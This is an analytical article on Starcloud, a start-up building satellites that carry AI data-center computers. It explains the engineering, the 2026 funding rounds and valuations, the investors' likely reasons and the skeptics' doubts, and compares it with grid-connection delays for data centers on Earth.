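# The investor case for Starcloud: why orbital AI data centers were valued at $1.1 billion in March 2026

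## Starcloud, its March 2026 funding round and the basics of computing in orbit

Starcloud is a start-up in Redmond, Washington, that builds satellites to carry AI computers. On March 30, Starcloud (2026) announced that it had raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion. By then it had flown one satellite, which weighed 60 kilograms.

Starcloud wants to build an orbital data center, one or more satellites that carry data-center-class computers and power them from their own solar panels. The case for it begins on the ground, where AI companies want electricity faster than power grids can supply it. A new data center often has to join an interconnection queue, the waiting list of projects that have asked to connect to a grid. A satellite needs no grid connection or land, but it has to be launched on a rocket, and technicians can't visit it to replace failed parts.

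### How a data center works in orbit

Starcloud plans to use a dawn-dusk orbit, which passes near the poles and follows the line between day and night. The plane of the orbit turns once a year, in step with the Earth's path around the sun, so the panels stay in sunlight almost all the time. Feilden, Oltean and Johnston (2024) estimated the energy gain in *Why we should train AI in space*, the company's early white paper. Over a year, the median solar farm in the United States produces 24% of what it would produce running at its peak around the clock. An array in this orbit would produce more than 95%, and its peak would be about 40% higher because no air dims the light. Together, these differences give about 5.5 times the energy from the same panel (95 ÷ 24 × 1.4), which is the basis for the founders' figure of over five times.

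The power then goes to the chips through a small battery that acts as a buffer. A solar-powered data center on the ground would need enough storage to last the night. Most AI computing runs on GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. The first one Starcloud flew was Nvidia's H100, a standard part in data centers on the ground. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips with very fast links between them. Inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests, can be done by a small group of chips largely on its own, so separate satellites are much better suited to inference than to training.

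Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. On Earth, air or water carries the heat away, but in a vacuum a satellite can only shed it through a radiator, a panel that emits heat as infrared light. The radiator has to be large, so it strongly affects the size and weight of these satellites.

Finally, a satellite has to send its results to users. It can transmit them by radio while passing over a ground station, or by laser to another satellite that relays them. Starcloud has chosen lasers and other companies' relay networks. According to ISS Tracker's *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network*, each satellite will carry two laser terminals from Starlink, SpaceX's broadband constellation, each able to transmit up to 25 gigabits per second over up to 4,000 kilometers.

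Some computing belongs in space because satellites can collect data faster than they can radio it to the ground. Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, said on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Greetings, Earthlings* that a radar satellite may collect five gigabytes of data a second and send down perhaps one gigabit a second when a ground station is in view. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so the satellite collects data forty times faster than it can send it, even before counting the time it spends out of reach. Johnston said operators throw away or never use about 90% of the data. A computer in orbit could process the raw images and send down only the position of a ship. This is an edge workload, meaning computing done close to where the data is collected, in this case on or near the satellite.

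Radiation in orbit can also corrupt a calculation or damage a chip. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) includes radiation and atmospheric re-entry, along with launch, power, cooling and networking, among the points on which orbital and ground-based systems have to be compared. Starcloud expects a satellite to last five or six years, about as long as its chips, and then to steer itself down and burn up. If the engines fail first, the satellite will take longer to fall. Starcloud calculated that a dead satellite in its highest orbit, at 850 kilometers, would take 16.2 years. The figure appears in its *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)*, part of its application to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites.

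Engineers compare orbital data center designs by specific mass, the kilograms of satellite launched per kilowatt of power delivered to the computers. The launch price is what a customer pays to put one kilogram into low Earth orbit, while the launch cost is what the rocket's operator spends on the flight. Specific mass multiplied by launch price gives the amount a customer pays to launch one kilowatt of computing. At 15 kilograms per kilowatt and $500 per kilogram, that amount is $7,500.

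Johnston estimates that computing in orbit would cost the same as computing on Earth at a launch price of around $500 per kilogram. He does not expect today's rockets to reach that price, and the plan relies on Starship, a heavy rocket that SpaceX has designed for reuse of both stages.

### From Lumen Orbit to Starcloud

Johnston had worked at the consultancy McKinsey on satellite projects for national space agencies. He told Sequoia Capital that he took a weekend trip to Starbase, the SpaceX site in Texas, where the scale of the Starship factories impressed him. He and Ezra Feilden, a friend who grew up in the same part of Britain, first looked at the old idea of collecting solar power in space and beaming it to Earth. Most of the energy would be lost on the way. But much of the new power on Earth was going to data centers anyway, so they asked whether it would be cheaper to put the data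 centers in space and use the power there.

The two of them and Adi Oltean started the company in January 2024, according to GeekWire, under the name Lumen Orbit. Feilden, the chief technology officer, had spent a decade working on satellites, mostly on solar arrays and other large structures that unfold in space. Oltean, the chief engineer, came from the Starlink network team and had earlier run language models on large GPU clusters at Microsoft. They went through Y Combinator, a program that gives young start-ups a little money and a few months of coaching in exchange for a stake. The launch post, Y Combinator's *Starcloud🚀 Data Centers in Space*, gave May 2025 as the date of the first flight. The flight slipped by six months, a short delay for a first satellite.

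The plan at that time was far larger than anything the company is now building, and it had a different purpose, which was to train the largest AI models. Feilden and colleagues described a single 5-gigawatt structure, using as much power as several large power stations produce, with a solar array 4 kilometers on a side and container-sized computer modules docked at the center. They estimated that a smaller, 40-megawatt cluster would cost $8.2 million over ten years in orbit, against $167 million on the ground. Both figures exclude the chips and other hardware that would cost about the same in either place.

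That comparison assumed a launch price of about $30 per kilogram. It also put the computers, panels and radiators on one 100-ton flight, although elsewhere in the paper the panels and radiators need about as many additional flights as the computers do. The $8.2 million figure is best read as the founders' projection for the distant future.

By 2026 Johnston had dropped training as a near-term goal. He told Sequoia's hosts that training a frontier model requires a cluster at least as big as the biggest on Earth, and that the biggest keeps growing. He also expects training to shrink to less than 1% of all AI work. He said the company had shown training in its first video mainly so that nobody could claim it was impossible. Many people claimed that anyway, and he told GeekWire that commenters had "fairly roundly pilloried" the company.

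The founders renamed the company Starcloud in 2025. Accounts of how much it had raised by then are patchy. The company says it designed, built and launched its first satellite with a $3 million pre-seed round (the earliest outside money). Data Center Dynamics' *Lumen Orbit raises more than 10m for AI training data centers* reported a larger round while the satellite was still being prepared, and the database entry Factories in Space's *Starcloud (Lumen Orbit)* (2024) showed at least $23.4 million by September 2025. The satellite may therefore have cost only $3 million, but the company had much more than that when the satellite launched.

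### What Starcloud-1 carried and ran

Starcloud-1 launched in November 2025 on a Falcon 9, SpaceX's current main rocket, alongside many other payloads. It carried five Nvidia GPUs, of which the H100 was by far the most powerful. One of the others, an A6000, failed during launch, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation to build data centres*.

Starcloud-1 was a test satellite, and its computer cannot run continuously. Starcloud embedded the electronics in a material that absorbs heat as it melts, which works only until the material has melted. Power was also limited. Johnston has said that the next satellite will generate about 8 kilowatts, around 100 times as much as Starcloud-1. That would give Starcloud-1 roughly 80 watts, while an H100 at full load draws several hundred.

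In orbit, Starcloud trained NanoGPT, a small language model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published for teaching, on the complete works of Shakespeare. The text fills a few megabytes, so the run showed only that the chip could train a model in orbit. Starcloud also fine-tuned an existing model, meaning it trained the model further, and processed radar images from the satellite operator Capella Space, work that The Next Web called the first commercial use.

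Starcloud's best-known claim, that it ran "a version of Gemini", Google's flagship AI model, is probably wrong, or at least imprecise. The company's page about the mission repeats the phrase but also quotes congratulations from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on first contact from space with "our highly efficient open source Gemma models". Gemma is a family of smaller Google models that anyone can download. Hassabis's laboratory makes both Gemini and Gemma, so his statement should be enough to conclude that the model was Gemma.

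The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book* (2026) noted that the list of firsts consists of the company's own claims, which nobody outside has verified. The public congratulations from Hassabis and Karpathy make it hard to doubt that the models ran. The claim of 100 times more GPU computing than any earlier spacecraft is plausible, since most chips sent up before were small processors for edge workloads, but it also comes from Starcloud.

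### The satellites still to come

Starcloud has described three further generations. The power figures below are for the panels' output, and the Starcloud-1 figure is derived from Johnston's comparison.

| Satellite | Launch | Mass | Power | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | November 2025 | 60 kg | about 0.08 kW | Test of an H100 in orbit |
| Starcloud-2 | Two planned for 2027 | 450 kg | about 8 kW | First paid computing, mainly edge workloads |
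| Starcloud-3 | 2028 to 2030, by Johnston's various estimates | 3 tons | 200 kW | Inference at prices that compete with the ground |
| Starcloud-4 | No date | No figure | No figure | Large structure assembled in orbit |

Starcloud-2 is about the size of an ordinary commercial satellite. Payload's *Starcloud Raises $170M Series A at $1.1B Valuation* lists an Nvidia GPU from the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, a server from Amazon's cloud business, and bitcoin-mining chips on board. Starcloud-2 will also be the first to cool itself with a large radiator that unfolds in orbit. Starcloud once advertised that the satellite would be fully operational by 2026.

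The valuation depends far more on Starcloud-3. SpaceNews' *Starcloud achieves unicorn status with $170 million raise for orbital data centers* reported that about 50 Starcloud-3 satellites should fit on one Starship, for a total of 10 megawatts per flight. Johnston describes a simple machine of panels, radiators, chips and two laser terminals, shaped to slide out of the slot SpaceX built to release its Starlink satellites. Customers would install the chips of their choice, and Starcloud would supply power, cooling and a connection, much as a landlord does in a data center on the ground. Johnston hopes the customers will eventually include hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that run very large cloud data centers.

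At three tons for 200 kilowatts, Starcloud-3 has a specific mass of about 15 kilograms per kilowatt. The white paper's cost table put 40 megawatts on a single 100-ton flight, which implies 2.5 kilograms per kilowatt, so real engineering has made the design six times heavier per kilowatt than the founders first assumed. To reach 15, the company still has to cut specific mass by almost a factor of four from Starcloud-2, the satellite now in preparation, which has 56 kilograms per kilowatt.

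Johnston told SpaceNews in the interview *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites* that the company aims to build a constellation of 88,000 satellites of this type, with a total power of about 20 gigawatts. At 200 kilowatts each, the satellites would total 17.6 gigawatts, and launching them 50 to a rocket would take 1,760 Starship flights. The company has applied to the FCC for permission but had not received it as of August 2026.

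Starcloud-4 is the structure from the 2024 white paper under a new name. SiliconANGLE's *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (2026) described a cylinder with container-shaped modules and a solar array of 2.5 square miles. That area may be a mistake for a length, because each side of the array in the white paper was 4 kilometers, or 2.5 miles. In a smaller side project, a Starcloud computer will travel to the moon in 2028 aboard a spacecraft from the company Firefly, according to *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* (Boyle, 2026).

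### The round of March 30, 2026

Starcloud raised the $170 million in two tranches as a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round from professional investors. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the first tranche, in which EQT Ventures also invested, and the two firms led the second together. EQT Ventures belongs to EQT, a private equity group that owns more than 70 data centers on the ground. Benchmark's partner Chetan Puttagunta joined Starcloud's board. Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Starcloud, reported the same amount, valuation and lead investors.

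The other participants were the venture firms NFX, Nebular, Adjacent, 776 Ventures, FUSE and Manhattan West, along with Y Combinator and the chipmaker Monolith Power Systems. Three well-connected individuals also invested, former Boeing chief executive Dennis Muilenburg, former Starbucks chief executive Kevin Johnson and retired Air Force general Stephen Wilson.

It is unclear whether Macquarie, the Australian financial group, belongs on that list. GeekWire and SpaceNews named Macquarie Capital as an investor. Payload instead wrote of "funds administered by Macquarie Capital", and a manager can place other people's money without risking its own. Starcloud then replaced its press release with a corrected version that does not mention Macquarie. An editor's note in Via Satellite's *Starcloud Raises $170M to Fund Orbital Data Center Plans* says the correction removed an investor, but doesn't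 name it. The investor was probably Macquarie, though neither company seems to have given a reason for the removal.

The reported totals also differ, though by less. Starcloud said it had raised $200 million in total, while Via Satellite reported more than $200 million. Adding the new $170 million to the $23.4 million in the September database entry gives $193.4 million, so rounding may explain most of the difference.

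Wayt and Hornstein reported in *Starcloud in Talks for $2.2 Billion Valuation as SpaceX Stirs Interest* that the $1.1 billion valuation included the new investment. It is therefore a post-money valuation, which is the value of the whole company, including the new cash, at the round's share price. Without that cash, the company was valued at $930 million. If all the investors in the round bought at that price, they received about 15% of the company in total. Their share could be larger, because Starcloud has not disclosed whether the first tranche was cheaper than the second.

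Starcloud said it would spend the money on a factory, new staff, future launch contracts, and designing and building Starcloud-3. It had 13 employees at the time, according to Payload, and wanted as many as 50 by the end of the year. In August it had 25. The factory is in Woodinville, near Redmond. SpaceNews reported its size as 3,000 square meters in March, but The Next Web reported 100,000 square feet, about three times as much, in August. Also in August, the company sold another $250 million of shares at a post-money valuation of $2.3 billion.

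## Why the backers paid this price, and what the price assumes

Starcloud's investors have published very little about why they invested. Two firms in the March round, Benchmark and NFX, have given reasons on the record, though neither seems to have explained how it arrived at $1.1 billion. The other backers' holdings and products offer some clues about their reasons. The detailed argument, with prices and dates, comes almost entirely from Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, whose job includes promoting the company.

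### What the investors have said

Chetan Puttagunta, the Benchmark partner who joined the board, gave his reasons in Starcloud's announcement. He believes the world is in the "early innings of a decades-long buildout of AI infrastructure" and that Starcloud has a way around the difficulty of building it all on Earth. He praised the engineers for breakthroughs in power and cooling and for new manufacturing methods, and called the company "exceptionally capital efficient".

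Of Puttagunta's reasons, capital efficiency has the best public support. Starcloud designed, built and launched its first satellite in 21 months, and says it spent $3 million doing so. The breakthroughs are harder to verify from outside, because the large unfolding radiator that every later satellite needs had not flown when Benchmark invested. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the radiator system had worked in vacuum chambers on the ground, so Puttagunta may have seen unpublished test results. The decades-long buildout would help the owner of an ordinary data center just as much. Puttagunta did not mention launch prices, customers or SpaceX.

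NFX made a fuller case in an essay by Morgan Beller and Daniel Museles, published before SpaceX listed its shares. They argue that infrastructure pays best when investors buy it early, and that it is already too late to do so in AI, where newcomers need billions of dollars to compete and prices already reflect the technology's widely recognized value. They write that space infrastructure is still open, but that 2026 is probably the last year in which early-stage investors can get large stakes. They expect several big winners in each part of the industry, with SpaceX as one of them, and call Starcloud a frontrunner in computing.

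This is a better argument for the price NFX first paid than for the price in March. According to NFX's *Space* page, the firm invested at the seed stage, when, as Beller and Museles recall, data centers in space sounded "borderline insane to the uninitiated". By March many investors wanted the shares, and by the essay's own reasoning, value that everyone can see is already in the price. NFX also owns part of Stoke, a rocket start-up that would benefit from the same enthusiasm. Still, the firm bought again in March and in August, so it presumably didn't think the shares had become too expensive.

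The other backers have said less. EQT's online portfolio entry, *Starcloud*, contains only the company's description of itself. The Y Combinator post is the founders' pitch, and the program seems to have published no investment case of its own. Alexis Ohanian, the founder of 776, talked to Bloomberg in June about SpaceX's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. According to a summary of the interview, *SpaceX IPO Feels Like Milestone Moment Says 766's Ohanian* (2026), he called the IPO a milestone for space technology. He granted that projections of a $29 trillion market and ten million people on Mars were big, but thought the potential was real. An investor can hold that view of the space industry without thinking any particular start-up is cheap.

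### What the backers own and sell

EQT has direct experience of the electricity shortage, so it has good reason to take Starcloud's starting point seriously. Its largest data center business is probably EdgeConneX, which it bought in 2020. According to Pulse 2.0's *EQT*, EdgeConneX has since grown its capacity nearly twentyfold and plans to develop more than 10 gigawatts of additional data centers, while access to power is becoming a key bottleneck.

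EQT also has a reason to invest even if it thinks Starcloud will probably fail. If computing did move to orbit, data centers on the ground would lose value, while a stake in Starcloud would pay off. This hedge would be far smaller than EQT's commitment to the 10 gigawatts on the ground. The entire March round, of which EQT Ventures bought only a part, is less than a tenth of one percent of the €269 billion in total assets that EQT manages (EQT, 2026).

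EQT later made two larger space investments. In June it agreed to buy Exolaunch, a German company that arranges launches and releases satellites from rockets. In August, EQT (2026) announced that it was co-leading a $1 billion round in ICEYE, which operates radar satellites. Exolaunch could help launch Starcloud's satellites, and ICEYE collects the kind of data that Starcloud hopes to process. But EQT made these investments after the March round and through separate funds, so they are weak evidence of a plan that included Starcloud.

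Monolith Power Systems has a simpler motive. It makes power management chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Space data center startup Starcloud raises $170M at $1.1B valuation* (2026), and a satellite full of GPUs needs many of them to convert the output of its solar panels into the steady low voltages that GPUs use. After the first flight, Johnston named power delivery as one of the parts that may need more attention. Monolith can profit from selling the chips and from learning how they hold up in orbit, even if its shares in Starcloud do badly.

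### The argument in six premises

Starcloud lists three advantages on its website: lower cost, room to grow to gigawatts, and faster deployment because satellites avoid permitting on Earth. Johnston's interviews add the conditions under which those advantages would make the company valuable. Put together, the argument has six premises:

1. New data centers on Earth wait years for permits and electricity, and Starcloud can put the same computing into orbit sooner.
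2. Sunlight in orbit makes computing cheaper there than on Earth once the launch price falls to about $500 per kilogram.
3. Starship, or another rocket, brings the launch price down that far, and Starcloud can buy enough flights in time.
4. Starcloud can keep AI chips cool in orbit, and the chips fail no more often there than on Earth.
5. Enough customers pay for computing in orbit, at first satellite operators and governments, and later companies with users on the ground.
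6. Starcloud keeps a profitable share of the business against SpaceX and other rivals.

A company worth tens of billions of dollars needs cheap launches, working chips, paying customers and a position it can defend, all at once. It also needs to be either faster or cheaper than the alternatives on the ground, though perhaps not both, since buyers who can't get electricity on the ground may pay extra for computing in orbit, and buyers who can wait may still choose orbit if it is cheaper. One of Sequoia's hosts asked Johnston what would happen if the regulations that slow building on Earth disappeared. He answered that space would still be cheaper, because a satellite needs no large batteries and far fewer panels. So he thinks the investor case doesn't depend on orbit being faster.

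It is less clear that speed could make up for a high launch price. Johnston told Payload that one of his business models works at the price of a Falcon 9 launch, but that the second does not work "under any scenario, really". The first is processing data for other satellites, and the second appears to be computing that competes with data centers on the ground. Nearly all of the 88,000 planned satellites would be for the second.

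Starcloud could survive a failure of Starship that would destroy its valuation. Johnston told Sequoia that edge contracts pay roughly a thousand times more per GPU-hour than contracts on the ground, and that Starcloud could keep launching small satellites for two or three years if Starship were late. According to the company's profile on Altss, an investor database, Starcloud-2 would generate more cash than it costs to build and launch. If so, Starcloud has a real business without Starship, but $1.1 billion is a lot to pay for a business of 8-kilowatt satellites.

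The two businesses also differ in how reliable the chips must be. Johnston estimates that a failure rate only 10% higher than on Earth would cancel all of Starcloud's energy savings, because the chips are so expensive. Those extra failures would matter little to a military customer paying a thousand times the ground price.

Some of the premises are in tension. Starcloud's cost advantage depends on cheap launches, and the rocket most likely to provide them belongs to SpaceX, which plans orbital data centers of its own. The same cheap launches that make Starcloud's business possible would therefore also strengthen its most dangerous competitor.

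### How a venture price works

Starcloud had almost no revenue to base a price on. Investors usually value such a company by estimating what it might be worth if it succeeds, then asking how likely success would have to be to justify the price.

None of the backers has published its calculation, so the numbers here are only an illustration. The $170 million bought about 15% of a company valued at $1.1 billion. Suppose the investors want 30% a year for eight years, a high return because most start-ups fail. Their money then has to grow by a factor of 1.3⁸, or about 8.2, to roughly $1.4 billion. Suppose also that Starcloud sells enough new shares in later rounds to cut their stake in half, to a little under 8%. For that stake to be worth $1.4 billion, the whole company has to be worth about $18 billion:

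$1.1 billion × 8.2 × 2 ≈ $18 billion

The $18 billion is an average across all possible outcomes. If Starcloud either succeeds or ends up worth nothing, the odds of success multiplied by the value of success must equal $18 billion. A success worth $50 billion would need odds of about 36%, and one worth $200 billion would need about 9%.

The required odds depend heavily on the return investors want. Those content with 20% a year would need a 19% chance of the $50 billion success, while those who want 40% would need a 65% chance. How much they recover in a failure matters much less. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which pay them back before the founders if someone buys the company cheaply. But even if the March investors recovered all their money in every failure, the odds they needed would fall only from 36% to 33%.

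Assuming that the March investors will keep half their stake may be too optimistic. Johnston puts the cost of Starcloud's infrastructure at less than $5 million per megawatt, not counting the customers' chips. At $5 million, the full 17.6-gigawatt constellation would cost $88 billion. Starcloud could borrow much of that or persuade customers to pay in advance, as owners of data centers on the ground often do. If it had to sell so many shares that the March investors kept only a quarter of their stake, a $50 billion success would have to be 72% likely.

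Suppose five things all have to go right: launches, chips, customers, competition, and an advantage in speed or cost. If they were independent, each would need about an 82% chance for overall odds of 36%, or about a 62% chance for overall odds of 9%. They aren't independent, as the case of SpaceX shows, but the calculation shows roughly how confident a buyer in March had to be. Someone who thought each condition was slightly more likely than not should have bought only if Starcloud could become one of the largest companies in its industry.

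Johnston thinks it can become larger than that. He told Sequoia that within ten years the world will spend close to $1 trillion a year on computing in space, "by far the largest market opportunity ever". Against that forecast, $1.1 billion looks cheap. If investors valued Starcloud at five times its yearly revenue, it would need $10 billion in revenue, about 1% of that spending, to be worth $50 billion, and about 4% to be worth $200 billion.

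Much of the trillion would go to chipmakers, however, and Starcloud's customers would bring their own chips. Johnston said one customer has signed a letter of intent, usually a non-binding agreement, at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If all 88,000 satellites sold power around the clock at that price, they would bring in about $4.6 billion a year. Starcloud would presumably also charge for hosting the chips. But a $50 billion valuation at five times revenue would require $10 billion a year, so hosting fees would have to bring in more than energy does, even with the whole constellation in orbit.

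The timing is also uncertain, and Johnston's own forecasts differ. He told Sequoia that at least half of all new computing capacity would go to space within five to ten years. He told GeekWire that the economics would turn in orbit's favor in three to five years, when it would still have less than 1% of new capacity, and that the tipping point would come in about a decade. On the slower schedule, an investor who wants to sell after eight years would have to sell before the tipping point. Like the March price, the return would then depend on what the buyer expected.

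### The August extension

On August 21, 2026, Starcloud announced that it had sold another $250 million of shares at a post-money valuation of $2.3 billion, in an extension of the same Series A. Manhattan West, an investment firm that had joined the March round, led the extension. StorageNewsletter's *Starcloud Raises $250 Million at $2.3 Billion Valuation to Scale AI* (2026), an edited copy of the announcement, lists Nvidia, Cisco Investments, Cedar Capital, Goanna Capital and Standard Capital as new investors. Benchmark, EQT, NFX, 776 and an earlier backer, Soma, bought more shares. Lauren Selig, who led the deal for Manhattan West with Ken Abdalla, became a non-voting board observer.

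The extension brought the total raised to $450 million. Starcloud said it would spend the new money on manufacturing, engineering work with Nvidia, and launches it had not yet booked. The work with Nvidia concerns the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, a computer that Nvidia is designing to withstand radiation and shed its heat through large radiators. Starcloud's satellites should be among the first to carry it.

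The August round valued Starcloud at $2.05 billion before the new money. On paper, the stake that the March investors had bought for $170 million was now worth about $317 million, or 1.9 times as much. Nobody outside the company knows whether any of them could have sold at that price.

For anyone buying in August, the odds had to be much better. With the same illustrative assumptions (30% a year for eight years, and a stake that later rounds cut in half), they work out as follows:

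| Value of Starcloud if it succeeds | Odds needed at the March price | Odds needed at the August price |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 90% | Over 100%, so never enough |
| $50 billion | 36% | 75% |
| $100 billion | 18% | 38% |
| $200 billion | 9% | 19% |

Technical news that would justify the change is hard to find. Starcloud launched nothing between March and August, and its second satellite slipped from late 2026 to 2027. It had hired staff and was setting up production lines in its new factory. Nvidia had already announced the Space-1 module in March, so only its decision to buy shares was new. The deal with Firefly to send a computer to lunar orbit, which Boyle reported, came more than a month after the extension.

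The timing of the talks makes a technical explanation even less likely. About a month after the March announcement, The Information reported that Starcloud was discussing a raise of at least $200 million at a valuation of around $2.2 billion, and ISS Tracker's *Starcloud seeks more orbital data center funding shortly after unicorn status* cited confirmation from a second source. Excluding the new money, that valued the company at about $2 billion. Nearly all of the rise, at least in Starcloud's asking price, therefore came within weeks.

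One explanation is that the March price was too low. Johnston told Payload at the time that Starcloud "could've easily taken three times the amount of capital" at that price, or about $510 million. A company can usually charge more for its next batch of shares when buyers want three times as many as it is selling. Benchmark may also have agreed on its price well before March 30, since it led the earlier of the two tranches.

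SpaceX probably accounts for much of the rest. Elon Musk had made orbital data centers a key part of SpaceX's pitch to investors before its IPO. Jayaprakash (2026) wrote in *Orbital data center startup Starcloud valued at US$2.3 billion in latest funding* that the IPO had revived interest in the whole space industry, including orbital data centers. Beller and Museles had predicted that the IPO would win over "anyone on the fence".

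SpaceX's IPO is an odd reason to pay more for Starcloud, because SpaceX is a rival. The IPO showed that stock market investors would fund orbital computing, which makes it more likely that Starcloud can one day list its own shares. But it also gave SpaceX more money for its own AI satellite, which according to SiliconANGLE will have about the same computing capacity as Starcloud-3. In March, Johnston told Payload that investors who wanted exposure to orbital computing had hardly anyone else to back. That selling point is weaker now that anyone with a brokerage account can buy SpaceX shares.

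The names on the August list are weaker evidence than they look, because some of these investors stood to benefit in other ways. Manhattan West already owned shares, and a higher price made those worth more. Nvidia sells the chips that Starcloud flies and gets an early test of its space module. Cisco sells networking equipment, and Aleem Rizvon of Cisco Investments spoke of bringing the company's data center expertise to "the emerging world of orbital data centers", which sounds like a supplier looking for a new market. The three purely financial newcomers had no known side benefits and also invested at the $2.3 billion valuation, but none of them seems to have said why.

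### The charge of hype

Sriram wrote for Reuters that the round announced in March showed a surge of "appetite" for bets on space infrastructure. Skeptics would call it fear of missing out, and some of the best evidence for that comes from the people selling, in remarks that don't address what a satellite costs or earns. Johnston told Payload that everybody wants a share in orbital computing, and asked "who else are you going to back?" Beller and Museles ended their essay by telling readers to consider it their "final opportunity".

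Starcloud's plans are also far larger than anything it has done. According to *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* (O'Callaghan, 2026), the world's data centers used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of about 47 gigawatts. Starcloud's constellation would use more than a third of that power. Its two satellites for 2027 will have a combined 16 kilowatts, about a millionth of the planned total.

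People who run data centers are among the doubters. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said in early 2026 that his company might eventually turn to satellites but that he wasn't "betting on that", according to GeekWire. Microsoft is one of the hyperscalers that Johnston hopes will seek a partner once Starship flies often, so Smith's opinion carries more weight than an ordinary critic's. He also has an interest in the question, since Microsoft has spent heavily on data centers on the ground. The Information found that many others in the industry were skeptical too.

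Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* considers it very unlikely that more than about 10% of new data center capacity will go to space in the next few years, but says it would be a fairly big deal if the companies betting on it were right. Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, gave GeekWire a lower forecast of less than 1% in three to five years. He and the skeptics therefore more or less agree about the near term and disagree about the decade after that. A venture investor can accept Forethought's odds and still buy if the success would be large enough.

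Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, made a more specific complaint, that Starcloud was raising money for rockets it could not yet book. Yet the same article says the round is "not speculative" because Starcloud has already flown hardware. That overstates what one small test satellite showed. It lowered the risk that a data center GPU would fail in orbit, but did not resolve the questions of launch price and large-scale cooling.

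Johnston doesn't dispute that Starcloud depends on someone else's rocket. He told Sequoia that critics sometimes base their calculations on the launch cost of a Falcon 9. He said Starcloud would be "a terrible business" if launch costs stayed where they are, but might be the biggest business ever if they fell.

That is a fair answer to critics who use today's prices, but not to those who expect Starship to work and still doubt Starcloud. If flights become cheaper for SpaceX, launch prices will fall only if SpaceX passes the savings on, and Johnston himself says SpaceX is building "one of the most entrenched monopolies of all time" in launch. A monopoly that also wants to sell computing in orbit could keep most of the savings.

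## Whether it is quicker to build in orbit than on Earth

The first premise in the case for Starcloud is that new data centers on Earth wait years for electricity and permits, and satellites could be running sooner. Philip Johnston blames the power supply more than the buildings. In MCJ's *AI Hits a Power Wall. Starcloud Launches Data Centers Into Orbit* (2026), an interview recorded in December 2025, he said that a data center is fairly easy to build and needs little permitting. But where the grid is full, someone also has to build a new source of power. His usual example is a 100-megawatt energy project, enough for one large data center. He says such a project takes five to ten years to permit, but the figure is rough, since he also said "decades" in the same answer.

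Johnston adds that each new data center costs more than the last on Earth and less than the last in space. The claim about Earth is plausible because companies take the sites with spare power and willing neighbors first. In orbit, each satellite is a copy of the last, and copies usually get cheaper as a factory makes more of them. But the batteries, solar panels and turbines for data centers on Earth are also made in factories and get cheaper in the same way. The dawn-dusk orbit, the best location in space, could also fill up.

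Johnston told MCJ that hyperscalers will realize within a couple of years that they can't grow nearly as fast as a competitor with computers in orbit. If he is right, speed alone could bring Starcloud its largest customers.

### The wait for electricity

American data centers used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, about 4.4% of the national total, according to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's December 2024 report for the Department of Energy. The laboratory projected 325 to 580 terawatt-hours for 2028, which would raise average demand from 20 gigawatts to between 37 and 66. Starcloud's full constellation, at 17.6 gigawatts, would roughly cover the low end of that increase.

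The United States can generate this much energy over a year, but delivering it to one site, by a certain date, at every hour, is hard. Spare capacity at a power station 500 miles away doesn't help if the lines in between are full. When a developer asks for 100 megawatts, the utility first studies whether the lines, transformers and power stations that serve the site could carry the extra load on the hottest or coldest day of the year. If they couldn't, someone has to pay for and build new equipment. Projects further back in the interconnection queue may have to wait for the result, because each new customer changes how much capacity is left for the next.

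Most grids have plenty of spare capacity outside peak hours. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new large customers if those customers gave up about 0.25% of their yearly consumption at times of high demand. That is more than the growth in the Berkeley laboratory's high projection. The estimate leaves out bottlenecks on particular lines, so some sites might still be unable to connect quickly. But it suggests that part of the shortage comes from the rules for connecting, which regulators can change much faster than anyone can build a power line.

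The waits are still long, according to recent figures collected in Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power…* (2026). The property firm JLL puts the average wait for a power connection in the main data center markets at more than four years. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found in July 2026 that developers in some American regions could wait as long as seven years. In Britain, most operators face a wait of three to eight years. The developer of an AI campus in Harlow, who already had land and planning permission, told a parliamentary committee that the project's next share of power would come in 2037. Johnston's figure of five to ten years therefore fits the slow end of the range fairly well, but not the typical project.

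Queues also exaggerate demand. Britain's list of customers waiting to join the high-voltage network grew by 460% in six months to reach 96 gigawatts in June 2025, roughly twice the country's peak demand. About 140 data centers accounted for 50 gigawatts of it. The British government concluded that speculative applications were inflating the list and hiding the projects that could go ahead. Its energy regulator, Ofgem, is consulting on fees and deadlines that would remove applicants who have no customer or no money. Space Daily pointed out that orbital computing has to compete with a grid that governments are reforming. Starcloud's first satellites meant to compete with data centers on Earth won't fly before 2028, and the queue for grid connections may be shorter by then.

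### Opposition from neighbors

On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 such measures to restrict construction in 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

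In October a Virginia senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium on data centers, Data Center Dynamics reported. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, so a ban there would matter far more than one in a small town. But it was only a proposal, and the state earns a lot of tax from the industry.

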